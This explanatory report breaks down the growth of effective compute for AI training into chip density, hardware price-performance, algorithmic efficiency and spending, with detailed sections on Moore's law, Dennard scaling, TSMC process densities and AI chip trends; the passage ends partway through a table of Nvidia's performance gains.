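# Effective compute growth: the contributions of chip density, hardware efficiency, algorithms and investment

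## What effective compute is and how its growth is divided among the drivers

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI system, multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the training methods use it. Researchers use it to measure two kinds of progress on one scale. AI companies have tended to train each new model with more computation than the last, and they keep finding methods that need less computation for the same result. If a company uses four times as much computation as before, with methods that are twice as efficient, its effective compute has risen eightfold.

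Discussions of effective compute usually list four sources of growth: denser chips, hardware that does more work per dollar and per watt, better algorithms and data, and higher spending by companies. These sources overlap. Denser chips are one of the main reasons hardware does more work per dollar, so multiplying all four together counts some of the growth twice.

### Training compute, loss and the efficiency multiplier

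A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and measures a chip's speed. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, took about a billion times as much, or some 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to an estimate by the AI research institute Epoch AI.

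Assessing what all this computation achieves requires a measure of how good a model is. Language models learn mainly through pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Pretraining loss is the average error of those predictions, usually on text that the developer kept out of the training data, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calls it log-perplexity. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and the much more capable GPT-4 at about 0.91 on the company's main test set, so small differences in loss can matter a lot.

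A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data or training compute. In the simplest version the loss L falls as a power of the training compute C:

L = k × C^(−b)

Here k and b are constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the formula's graph is a straight line that slopes down. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 11 per cent.

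Better methods move the line. Suppose a new method reaches any given loss with a third of the compute that an older, reference method needs. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method then does as well as a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old one, and 3 × 10²⁵ is its effective compute. In general,

E = A × C

where E is effective compute, C is training compute and A is the efficiency gain over the reference method, in this case 3. To write A as a single number is to assume that it is the same at every scale of training compute, although some improvements help large training runs more than small ones.

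Most researchers call the growth of A over time "algorithmic progress", meaning the fall in the training compute needed for a given result. In an essay for its newsletter, Epoch AI prefers "software progress", because much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares the adjustment to correcting for inflation. A FLOP could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012, much as a dollar buys different amounts in different years, so comparisons across time have to account for the change. A has no single true value, because it depends on the result that the researcher holds fixed, just as a price index depends on the basket of goods. For example, training data full of computer code might cut the compute needed for a given score on a programming test tenfold but only slightly reduce the compute needed for a given score on a test of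 general knowledge.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also fits the definition poorly. It can greatly reduce the compute that developers who are behind need to reproduce an existing result, but it doesn't give the leading developer the same gain. According to the newsletter essay from Epoch AI, if the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distilling from it does not let anyone reach a higher capability with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

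Still, training compute C can mislead badly on its own. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The company attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, which C does not measure.

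### Where the idea came from

The first half of the identity came from OpenAI's 2018 blog post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which most later authors cite as *AI and Compute*. It estimated the training compute of well-known systems from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, in 2017. Over that span, the compute of the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Faster chips were part of the reason, but OpenAI thought the larger part was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. The post mentions algorithms and data only as hard to track.

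In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI measured how much less compute it took to match AlexNet as methods improved, and found a 25-fold saving by 2018. They multiplied this by the 300,000-fold growth in compute used for the largest experiments, because researchers had more compute and each unit of it did more. This gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in the effective compute available to those experiments.

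Hernandez and Brown define effective compute by asking how much compute it would have taken to bring the methods of 2012 up to the performance of 2018 by scaling them up, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". They had first considered asking what an elite team from 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the answer. Running the old methods at modern scale is usually too expensive, so they suggested extrapolating from scaling laws to estimate how much compute those methods would have needed.

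They called the 7.5 million figure speculative and thought the figure of 25 was probably too low. A method that starts from AlexNet's performance leaves out the advance made by AlexNet itself, which reached a level that no earlier system had reached with any amount of compute.

### What training compute consists of

C has parts of its own:

C = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time

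Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. It is always below 100 per cent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. AlexNet makes a convenient example. Its creators trained it for five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI training uses, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 33 per cent:

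2 × (1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 0.33 × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Counting the network's operations per image and multiplying by the number of images it processed gives a total within 10% of this one. For many commercial models, outsiders lack the details for such a count and must also guess the utilisation or the number of chips.

The number of chips is spending divided by the price of a chip. Putting that into the formula and regrouping gives

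C = spending × (peak FLOP/s ÷ price) × utilisation × training time

The term in brackets is price-performance, the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys. Spending here means the purchase price of the hardware that a run occupies. The run itself costs much less, because the company keeps using the chips afterwards. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the process as two conversions. Price-performance turns dollars into FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency turns FLOP into performance.

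A company short of electricity rather than money could instead express its training compute as the product of the power available to the chips, their energy efficiency (FLOP/s per watt), utilisation and training time. This regroups the terms of the same C without adding a new factor.

Transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of chip area, acts through terms already in these formulas, so it has no term of its own. With more transistors in the same area, a designer can fit more arithmetic units on a chip, which raises its FLOP/s. If the cost of making that area rises more slowly than the transistor count, each FLOP/s becomes cheaper. Smaller transistors also tend to use less energy per operation. Pilz and colleagues name rising density as one cause of better price-performance, along with specialised chip design and number formats with fewer digits.

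Multiplying growth in chip density by growth in hardware price-performance counts much the same improvement twice. Under Moore's law, density doubles about every two years, and Pilz and colleagues report that the price-performance of AI chips doubled at about that pace between 2006 and 2021. Ten years of such growth make hardware 32 times better per dollar, but including density as a separate driver raises the figure to 1,024. Counting energy efficiency as well would raise it again.

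Epoch AI has measured most of the factors of C for frontier models released since 2018. In the median fit, the number of chips per training run grew 1.69× a year, training time 1.53× and peak FLOP/s per chip 1.41×. These multiply to about 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× Epoch AI found for training compute directly. The figures differ because developers disclose different details for different models, so each trend is fitted to a different set of models. Utilisation rose perhaps 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had an estimate of it.

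The border between A and C is partly a convention, and utilisation blurs it. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, observes that engineers have to work hard to keep utilisation steady as chips get faster and clusters get larger. If they succeed, an outsider sees constant utilisation and a bigger training run, and counts the engineers' work as growth in compute. Studies also draw the line in different places. Hernandez and Brown left out gains from better GPU software, while Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) captures some of them and gives this as one reason it finds faster progress.

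In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, improvements in A also take effect sooner than improvements in the hardware part of C, because better software raises the effective compute of every chip already in service, while better hardware helps only as companies buy new chips.

### Adding up growth rates

Because E is a product, yearly growth factors multiply. If C grows 5× in a year and A grows 3×, E grows 15×, not 8×. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

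log(growth of E) = log(growth of A) + log(growth of C)

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, extend this to the time horizon, a measure of what AI systems can do. It is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. They assume only that the time horizon is a smooth function of A × C. Differentiating that function shows that the time horizon's growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of A and C, times a multiplier. Under this assumption, a 10 per cent gain in efficiency raises the time horizon exactly as much as 10 per cent more compute.

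Published estimates give growth as a doubling time, a yearly factor, or a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. A doubling time of T months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/T), and the base-10 logarithm of that factor is the number of orders of magnitude per year.

| Doubling time (months) | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.41× | 0.15 |
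| 12 | 2× | 0.30 |
| 8.4 | 2.7× | 0.43 |
| 7.6 | 3× | 0.48 |
| 5.2 | 5× | 0.70 |
| 3.6 | 10× | 1.00 |
| 3.1 | 15× | 1.18 |
| 2.1 | 50× | 1.70 |

Large disagreements about growth can look small when expressed as doubling times. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8× per year, with a range of 1.8× to 5.3×. Over five years, the gain would be about 20-fold at the low end and 4,000-fold at the high end.

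When the growth in E is divided among the drivers by subtraction, each driver's share depends on the order in which they are counted. Suppose E rises from 1 to 15 because compute grows 5× and efficiency grows 3×. If compute comes first, it raises E from 1 to 5 and so seems to account for 4 of the 14 units gained. If efficiency comes first, it raises E from 1 to 3, and compute seems to account for the other 12. Logarithms remove this dependence on order, so the usual practice is to divide the logarithm of each driver's growth by the logarithm of the total growth.

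Realistic values of A give very different growth rates for effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4× to 6×. The 2024 estimate of A is commonly rounded to 3× a year. The newsletter essay from Epoch AI gives 10× as its author's best guess when training after pretraining is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×. If training compute grows 5× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year when A is 3× and 50× a year when A is 10×. Over three years, that growth compounds to about 3,400× or 125,000×.

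The table below splits the 5× growth among the number of chips, training time and chip speed in the proportions that Epoch AI measured for models since 2018. Rounding makes each column add up to 101.

| Driver | Share of growth if A grows 3× a year | Share of growth if A grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 24% | 17% |
| Training time | 20% | 14% |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 16% | 11% |
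| Algorithms and data (A) | 41% | 59% |

Algorithms and data go from the smaller share of the growth to the larger, though the hardware and spending haven't changed. In Hernandez and Brown's figures for 2012 to 2018, algorithms account for only about a fifth of the growth, because compute was then growing roughly tenfold a year. These shares describe how the growth divides up, but they reveal little about its causes. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so if a company stopped buying chips, A would probably grow more slowly too.

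The table has no row for transistor density, whose contribution is already included in the rows for chip speed and, through lower prices, the number of chips. As a rough estimate, if density doubles every two years and each doubling also doubles FLOP/s per dollar, density contributes 1.41× a year. That is 13 per cent of the growth in effective compute in the slower case and 9 per cent in the faster one.

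## The industry record of transistor density

The idea that density doubles every two years comes from Moore's law, which Gordon Moore proposed in 1965 and revised in 1975. But Moore was counting the components on a chip, which also increase when chips get bigger. Density has grown more slowly, at about 1.3× a year from 1971 to 2010 and about 1.15× a year in the most advanced manufacturing since 2018.

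### Moore's two forecasts

A chip, or die, is a small rectangle of silicon that carries transistors (electrically controlled switches) and the wires between them. Manufacturers make many dies at once on a silicon disc called a wafer and then cut them apart.

Moore was head of research at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote his first forecast. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) looked for the number of components per circuit that minimizes the cost of each one. Adding components to a piece of silicon spreads its cost over more of them, but more complex circuits are more likely to be faulty, so beyond some point the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the lowest-cost number was about 50 components. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for ten years and reach 65,000 in 1975. According to the Computer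 History Museum's *1965*, he extrapolated from only five data points.

Ten years later the forecast had held up. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth in components per chip since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into three factors. Chips had become 20 times larger, finer lines had raised density 32-fold, and cleverer design, which left less of the surface to insulation and wiring, had contributed the remaining factor of about 100. Density had therefore risen about 3,200-fold, or 1.7× a year, while the number of components per chip doubled every year. Moore thought design could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

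The revised forecast proved accurate for decades. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors on about 12 mm² of silicon, and the company's six-core Core i7 of 2010 had 1.17 billion on about 240 mm². The number of transistors grew 1.40× a year, almost exactly Moore's rate. But the later die was 20 times as large, so density grew only 1.30× a year, doubling every 2.7 years.

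### Dennard scaling and why it ended

For the first few decades, shrinking a transistor also made it faster and cut its power use. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) at IBM worked out the rules for shrinking transistors this way in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. In the type of transistor they studied, current flows through a channel in the silicon when the voltage on the gate, an electrode above the channel, exceeds a threshold. A thin insulator separates the gate from the channel. If engineers shorten only the channel, the gate loses some of its control over the current.

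Dennard and colleagues proposed dividing every dimension, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor κ. They also divided the voltages by κ and multiplied the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same. The rest follows in steps:

1. The current through the transistor falls by a factor of κ.
2. Its capacitance, the charge it needs per volt, also falls by κ. The area shrinks by κ², but the thinner insulator offsets part of that.
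3. Switching time is proportional to capacitance × voltage ÷ current, so it falls by κ and the transistor is κ times faster.
4. Power is voltage × current, so it falls by κ².
5. Area falls by κ² as well, so power per unit area doesn't change.

With a scaling factor of κ = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times faster, so it does 2.8 times as much switching per second for the same power. The researchers tested the scaling rules by building transistors at two scales, with κ = 5. Once they rescaled voltage and current by five, the two sets of measurements nearly coincided.

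A transistor below its threshold voltage still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows exponentially as that voltage is lowered. The rate of this growth was one property that did not scale, because it depends on temperature rather than on the transistor's size. In the chips examined in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006), lowering the threshold by 0.1 volts raised leakage about tenfold at high operating temperatures.

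In the 1970s engineers could ignore leakage in most circuits. By the "90 nm" generation of the mid-2000s, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage made up a significant part of a fast chip's power. Lowering the voltages further would have raised total power for the same performance, so voltage stopped falling in proportion to transistor size. If dimensions shrink by a factor of 1.4 and speed rises by the same factor at constant voltage, power per unit area doubles. Dennard and colleagues projected a fourfold rise in power per unit area over two generations.

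The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard's scaling rules, because chips with ever more transistors would eventually have melted. Density kept rising after the rules broke down, because leakage stopped engineers from running all the transistors ever faster but not from making them smaller. Clock speeds levelled off, and designers used the extra transistors to add processor cores that work in parallel, which suits the arithmetic of neural networks. Dennard and colleagues calculated that two more generations could put four times as many processors on a chip at the same total power, each about 32 per cent faster, whereas the 1974 rules would have made each twice as fast.

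Engineers also changed the transistor itself. The insulator had become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it, so in 2007 Intel moved to a hafnium-based material that could be thicker. Later designs wrapped the gate around three sides of the channel. Jacobs explains in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* that the newest designs surround the channel completely, which reduces leakage.

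### What "5 nm" means, and how dense chips are

The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and names it after a length, such as 5 nm. The name once matched a real dimension, usually the length of the gate. Now a smaller number only means a newer and denser process. In N5, the "5 nm" process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, neighbouring gates are 51 nm apart and the finest wires repeat every 28 nm.

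A single length cannot describe a modern process, because much of the gain in density comes from rearranging circuits. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports on an SMIC chip whose finest wires are closer together than those of Intel's more advanced 18A process. The chip still has 38 per cent fewer transistors per unit area than 18A.

Analysts therefore calculate density from the dimensions of two standard circuits: a NAND gate, which has four transistors, and a flip-flop, which stores one bit and has about 32. If g is the distance between gates and h is the height of a row of circuits, the usual formula is

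logic density = 0.6 × 4 ÷ (3 × g × h) + 0.4 × 32 ÷ (19 × g × h)

The NAND gate is three gate spacings wide and the flip-flop is 19. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* applies this to microscope images of an Apple processor made with N5, which show a gate spacing g of 51 nm and a cell height h of 210 nm, and calculates a density of 137.6 million transistors per mm². Many people in the industry had assumed 171 million because they multiplied the density of TSMC's previous process, N7, by the 1.8-fold improvement TSMC had advertised, which was based on the area of a particular processor core. Logic density actually improved 1.52-fold, less than the 1.96-fold implied by reading the names "7 nm" and "5 nm" literally. Whole chips also support the lower density estimate. Apple's first N5 processor has 11.8 billion transistors on 88 mm², or 134 million per mm².

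| TSMC process | Start of volume production | Logic density (million transistors per mm²) | Growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | 91 | |
| N5 | 2020 | 138 | 1.23× |
| N3E | late 2023 | 215 | 1.14× |
| N2 | late 2025 | 236–313 | 1.05×–1.21× |

The first three densities are from Angstronomics, which derived the one for N3E from TSMC's announcements rather than from measurements. Estimates for N2 differ. The analysis firm TechInsights puts it at 313 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*, while TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) gives 236 million, citing unnamed sources. TSMC advertises up to 20 per cent more density than N3E for pure logic, which would be about 258 million. TechInsights probably counts differently, since its figure would otherwise mean that TSMC had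 greatly understated its own progress.

From N7 to N2, density grew between 1.14× and 1.18× a year, doubling roughly every four to five and a half years. Intel and Samsung also began producing "2 nm-class" chips in 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* reports, but TechInsights puts both below 240 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's next process, A16, due to enter production in the second half of 2026, is only 7 to 10 per cent denser than N2, according to Ohara (2026), in *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明*.

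AI chips do not reach these densities, because they need larger, faster circuits. With TSMC's high-performance layout, N5 reaches about 92 million transistors per mm², close to the average for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. The GPUs used to train AlexNet, released in 2010, had about 5.8 million per mm². The H100 is about 17 times denser, so density grew 1.27× a year between the two. The slowdown since 2018 hardly shows in that comparison. AI chips often use a process some years after its introduction, so the slowdown reaches them late.

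If transistor density grows 1.15× a year, it accounts for about 5 per cent of the growth in effective compute, compared with 13 per cent if it doubles every two years. Both figures assume that each doubling of density still doubles FLOP/s per dollar and that algorithms and data improve 3× a year.

### Why some circuits have nearly stopped shrinking

The figures in the table are for logic, the circuits that do the calculating. A chip also needs memory, mostly a kind called SRAM that sits next to the logic, and analogue circuits that handle power and signals from outside. The density of both has increased more slowly than that of logic.

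TSMC's SRAM density in its 7 nm generation was 25 megabits per mm², according to Jones (2025) in *IEDM 2025*. The company reports about 38 for N2, so memory became 1.5 times denser while logic became roughly 2.6 to 3.5 times denser. The SRAM cell did not shrink between N5 and N3E. Much of the recent gain in logic came from rearranging the layout, for example by using fewer channels per transistor, but an SRAM cell is a tightly packed group of six transistors with little left to rearrange.

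Analogue circuits are hard to shrink for more basic reasons. Moore pointed out in 1965 that capacitors and inductors store energy in a volume, so they can't shrink far and still do the same job. Many analogue transistors also have to stay large to handle higher voltages or to match one another closely.

The density of a whole chip rises considerably less than that of its logic, because SRAM and analogue circuits shrink less. When TSMC announced its first 3 nm process, it promised 1.7 times the logic density of N5, 1.2 times the SRAM density and 1.1 times the analogue density. A chip whose area on N5 is 50 per cent logic, 30 per cent SRAM and 20 per cent analogue would shrink to 0.5/1.7 + 0.3/1.2 + 0.2/1.1 = 0.73 of that area, making it only 1.38 times denser.

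### More transistors without more density

A manufacturer can also put more transistors on a chip by making the die larger, but the machines that print circuit patterns can expose at most 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²) at a time. The H100's die, at 814 mm², is already close to that limit.

Large dies are also wasteful because, as Moore noted in 1965, they are more likely to contain a defect. If a wafer has an average of one fatal defect per 10 cm², scattered at random, about 90 per cent of 1 cm² dies will be free of defects, but only 45 per cent of 8 cm² dies. Designers can recover some of the defective dies by building in spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones.

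Chipmakers get past the limit by putting several dies in one package and connecting them closely enough to work as a single chip. Moore had suggested that building large systems from separately packaged parts might prove cheaper. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, joins two dies of 104 billion transistors each, 208 billion in total. Eight stacks of memory, each made of several dies, surround them. Stacking increases the number of transistors per square millimetre of the package, but not per square millimetre of silicon.

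A package with two dies can have twice the peak FLOP/s of a package with one, which counts as hardware progress when growth in chip speed is measured in FLOP/s per chip. But the package also uses twice as much silicon, which the buyer pays for. The second die raises FLOP/s per dollar only if joining the dies saves money elsewhere.

### The research needed to keep density rising

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that the doubling of chip density described by Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

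"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" collects the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world. It divides each year's spending by the average income of male US graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The paper measures the results of the research by the growth rate of transistors per chip, which it assumes stayed constant at a doubling every two years. Research productivity, defined as this growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell 18-fold, or by half every ten years.

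The factor of 18 depends on which research spending is counted. In 1970, 75 per cent of Intel's patents concerned semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8 per cent did, and much of its later research may therefore have had little to do with Moore's law. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, the factor fell to 8. A broader measure gave 26. Counting only Intel's spending gave a factor of about 350, but this mostly reflects the company's own growth, since it accounted for just 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

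Even a factor of 8 is a large decline, and the estimate is cautious because it assumes constant growth. Any slowdown in Moore's law would mean that productivity had fallen further. But the measure counts only transistors per chip, so it misses any gains from the part of the extra research that went into saving energy or making better memory.

### Cost per transistor

Moore's original argument was about cost. He expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall by 90% between 1965 and 1970, and in 1975 he reported that the cost per function had fallen several thousand-fold since integrated circuits first appeared. It is hard to establish whether the cost per function is still falling, because manufacturers keep wafer prices confidential.

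The best-known recent figure is $30,000, the price TSMC was rumoured to be planning to charge for an N2 wafer. Jones, whose firm TechInsights models chip costs, estimates that a 3 nm wafer sells for thousands of dollars less than $20,000 in large volumes. At $30,000, customers would pay more than 1.5 times as much for 1.15 times the density, so each transistor would cost at least 30 per cent more.

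Jones doubts the rumour, with some reason. Before 3 nm production began, customers told TechInsights that its estimate was too low, but the firm says TSMC's accounts later showed that the estimate was right. But transistors could become more expensive even if an N2 wafer costs less than $30,000. If a 3 nm wafer costs $18,000, an N2 wafer must cost less than about $20,700 for the price per transistor to fall. These prices include TSMC's profit. The price of a working transistor also depends on how many dies on each wafer are usable.

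### Has Moore's law ended?

In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead, while Intel's then chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, took the opposite view, according to the encyclopedia article *Moore's law*. Both had commercial reasons, since Huang was defending the prices of new graphics cards and Gelsinger was trying to win customers for Intel's factories.

They were also talking about different quantities. Huang said that chips no longer deliver twice the performance for the same money every year and a half or two. Gelsinger was counting transistors per package, and predicted a trillion by 2030. The slower growth of density and the rising price of wafers support Huang, although the evidence on cost is thin. Gelsinger has a good case on the number of transistors. Doubling the 4004's 2,300 transistors every two years gives 218 billion for 2024, and the B200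 had 208 billion. Nvidia needed two dies to reach that count, and a single die would have been about two years behind Moore's schedule.

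## Measurements of AI chips' speed, price and energy use

Since 2023, AI chips' performance per dollar has grown about 1.49× a year and their performance per watt roughly 1.3× to 1.4× a year, while transistor density in the most advanced manufacturing has grown about 1.15× a year. Much of the difference comes from chips that calculate with numbers that have fewer bits and include special circuits for multiplying matrices.

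The FP32 format stores each number in 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, and the newest AI chips can also work with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but quicker to process, so a chip's peak speed depends on the format. A trend in FLOP/s is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which format it uses.

### Datasets of chips and the trends in them

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu made one of the earlier estimates, for Epoch AI, using the prices and FP32 speeds of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. They found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 1.33× a year. The 26 GPUs in the sample that researchers had used for well-known AI models improved faster, at 1.40× a year, but the interval of 1.25× to 1.57× includes 1.33×, so the difference could be chance. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also suspected that researchers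 had moved to better GPUs over time, which would raise the trend without faster progress in hardware.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, focused on 47 chips common in AI research between 2010 and 2023. Epoch AI has since built a database of over 180 AI chips, with specifications from manufacturers' datasheets. Several of its newer trends come from that database, including the FP16 speed trend in Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (2024). The table gives these estimates as yearly factors.

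| What grew | Chips | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 speed | 45 AI chips, 2010–2023 | 1.35× | 1.31×–1.39× |
| FP16 speed | Database of over 170 AI chips, to 2024 | 1.36× | |
| Speed in AI work | AI chips since 2015 | 1.6× | |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 1.33× | 1.29×–1.36× |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 33 AI chips, 2010–2023 | 1.39× | 1.27×–1.54× |
| Performance per dollar | 24 AI chips sold in 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 1.36×–1.66× |
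| FP32 speed per watt | 43 AI chips, 2010–2023 | 1.26× | 1.23×–1.29× |
| FP16 speed per watt | Leading AI chips, to 2024 | 1.40× | |

The interval for the 470 GPUs is a 95 per cent interval, and the others are 90 per cent. The 1.6× figure is from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026. It is higher than the two rates above it, probably because it includes gains from the faster formats that newer chips can use.

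*Trends in AI* by Epoch AI currently gives 1.49× as its headline growth rate for performance per dollar. Epoch AI added up the performance of all the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so the trend excludes the doubling of speed that ordinarily comes from halving the length of the numbers.

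Three years is a short period for such a trend, because it covers little more than one change of chip generation. Performance per dollar rose only 6 per cent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A change in the mix of customers also raised the average. In early 2025 buyers spent over $4 billion a quarter on the H20, a chip for the Chinese market with about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, but by the end of the year its sales no longer appeared in the data.

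Progress looks slower over a longer period. According to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 1.32× a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate for leading chips was 30 per cent a year. If effective compute grows 15× a year, performance per dollar accounts for about 10 per cent of the growth at 1.32× and 15 per cent at 1.49×.

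The figures for energy are less consistent. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency doubles every two years. The overview also gives 40 per cent a year, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be only 29 per cent a year. It also reports that Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020, or 32 per cent more each year.

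In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT found faster growth in speed with a different sample of 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centres between 2007 and 2025. FP16 speed grew 1.62× a year and release prices grew 1.15×, so speed per dollar grew 1.41×. Among only the most powerful GPUs of each year, speed grew 1.69× and prices grew 1.23×, so the gain per dollar was slightly smaller.

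Del Sozzo and colleagues' FP16 trend is much steeper than Rahman's, largely because they used FP32 speeds for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from before 2016, which had no FP16 hardware. Their trend therefore includes the speed gained by moving from FP32 to FP16, as well as the arrival of matrix circuits in 2017. It is suitable for estimating what AI developers could get from the best hardware of each year, but the fixed-format trends are better for measuring how much chips improved at the same task.

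### Shorter numbers, matrix units and sparsity

A multiplier circuit works like long multiplication, combining every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the length of both numbers cuts the work to about a quarter. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a set of slides by Nvidia's chief scientist, gives figures for an old 45 nm process. A 32-bit (FP32) multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a circuit of 7,700 square micrometres, compared with 1.1 picojoules and 1,640 square micrometres for a 16-bit (FP16) multiplication. Shorter numbers also use less memory and take less time to move.

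Using fewer bits per number reduces accuracy. Four bits can represent only 16 values, too few for the wide range of numbers in a neural network. Dally's slides describe a remedy in which each group of 16 to 64 numbers has its own scale factor, so the available values can be spread over the range that the group needs. Nvidia's 4-bit format uses a version of this method.

Chip designers have little room to go below 4 bits per number, and Epoch AI judges that the industry had taken most of the easy gains from shorter numbers by 2025. But chips can still get faster at 4 bits. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia's announced Rubin chip would do 50,000 trillion 4-bit (FP4) operations per second, more than three times as many as its predecessor, the B300.

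Matrix units save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. Before a chip can calculate anything, it must fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. In Dally's figures, this overhead uses about 30 picojoules, while one FP16 multiplication and addition together use only 1.5, an average of about 16 picojoules per operation with overhead included. In 2017 Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, circuits with an instruction that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third, which takes 128 operations. The arithmetic uses 110 picojoules and the overhead is still about 30, so the energy per operation falls to about 1.1 picojoules. Neural networks can use this instruction for most of their work because they consist mostly of matrix multiplications.

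Moving from FP32 to FP16 on matrix units raised speed about eightfold on average across the AI chips in Epoch AI's 2023 sample, and about 15-fold on the H100. Both the shorter number format and the matrix units contributed to this gain, but the data do not separate their effects.

Sparsity is the practice of skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips have supported one form of it since 2020. If at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in a matrix are zero, the chip skips them and its peak speed doubles. But many networks lack this pattern unless developers create it, so Del Sozzo and colleagues report trends with and without sparsity.

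### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Dally's slides trace the peak speed of a single Nvidia chip from 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100. That is a 1,000-fold gain in about ten years, or 2× a year, which Dally divides into four factors:

| Source | Factor | Share of the gain (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from FP32 to 8 bits | 16× | 40% |
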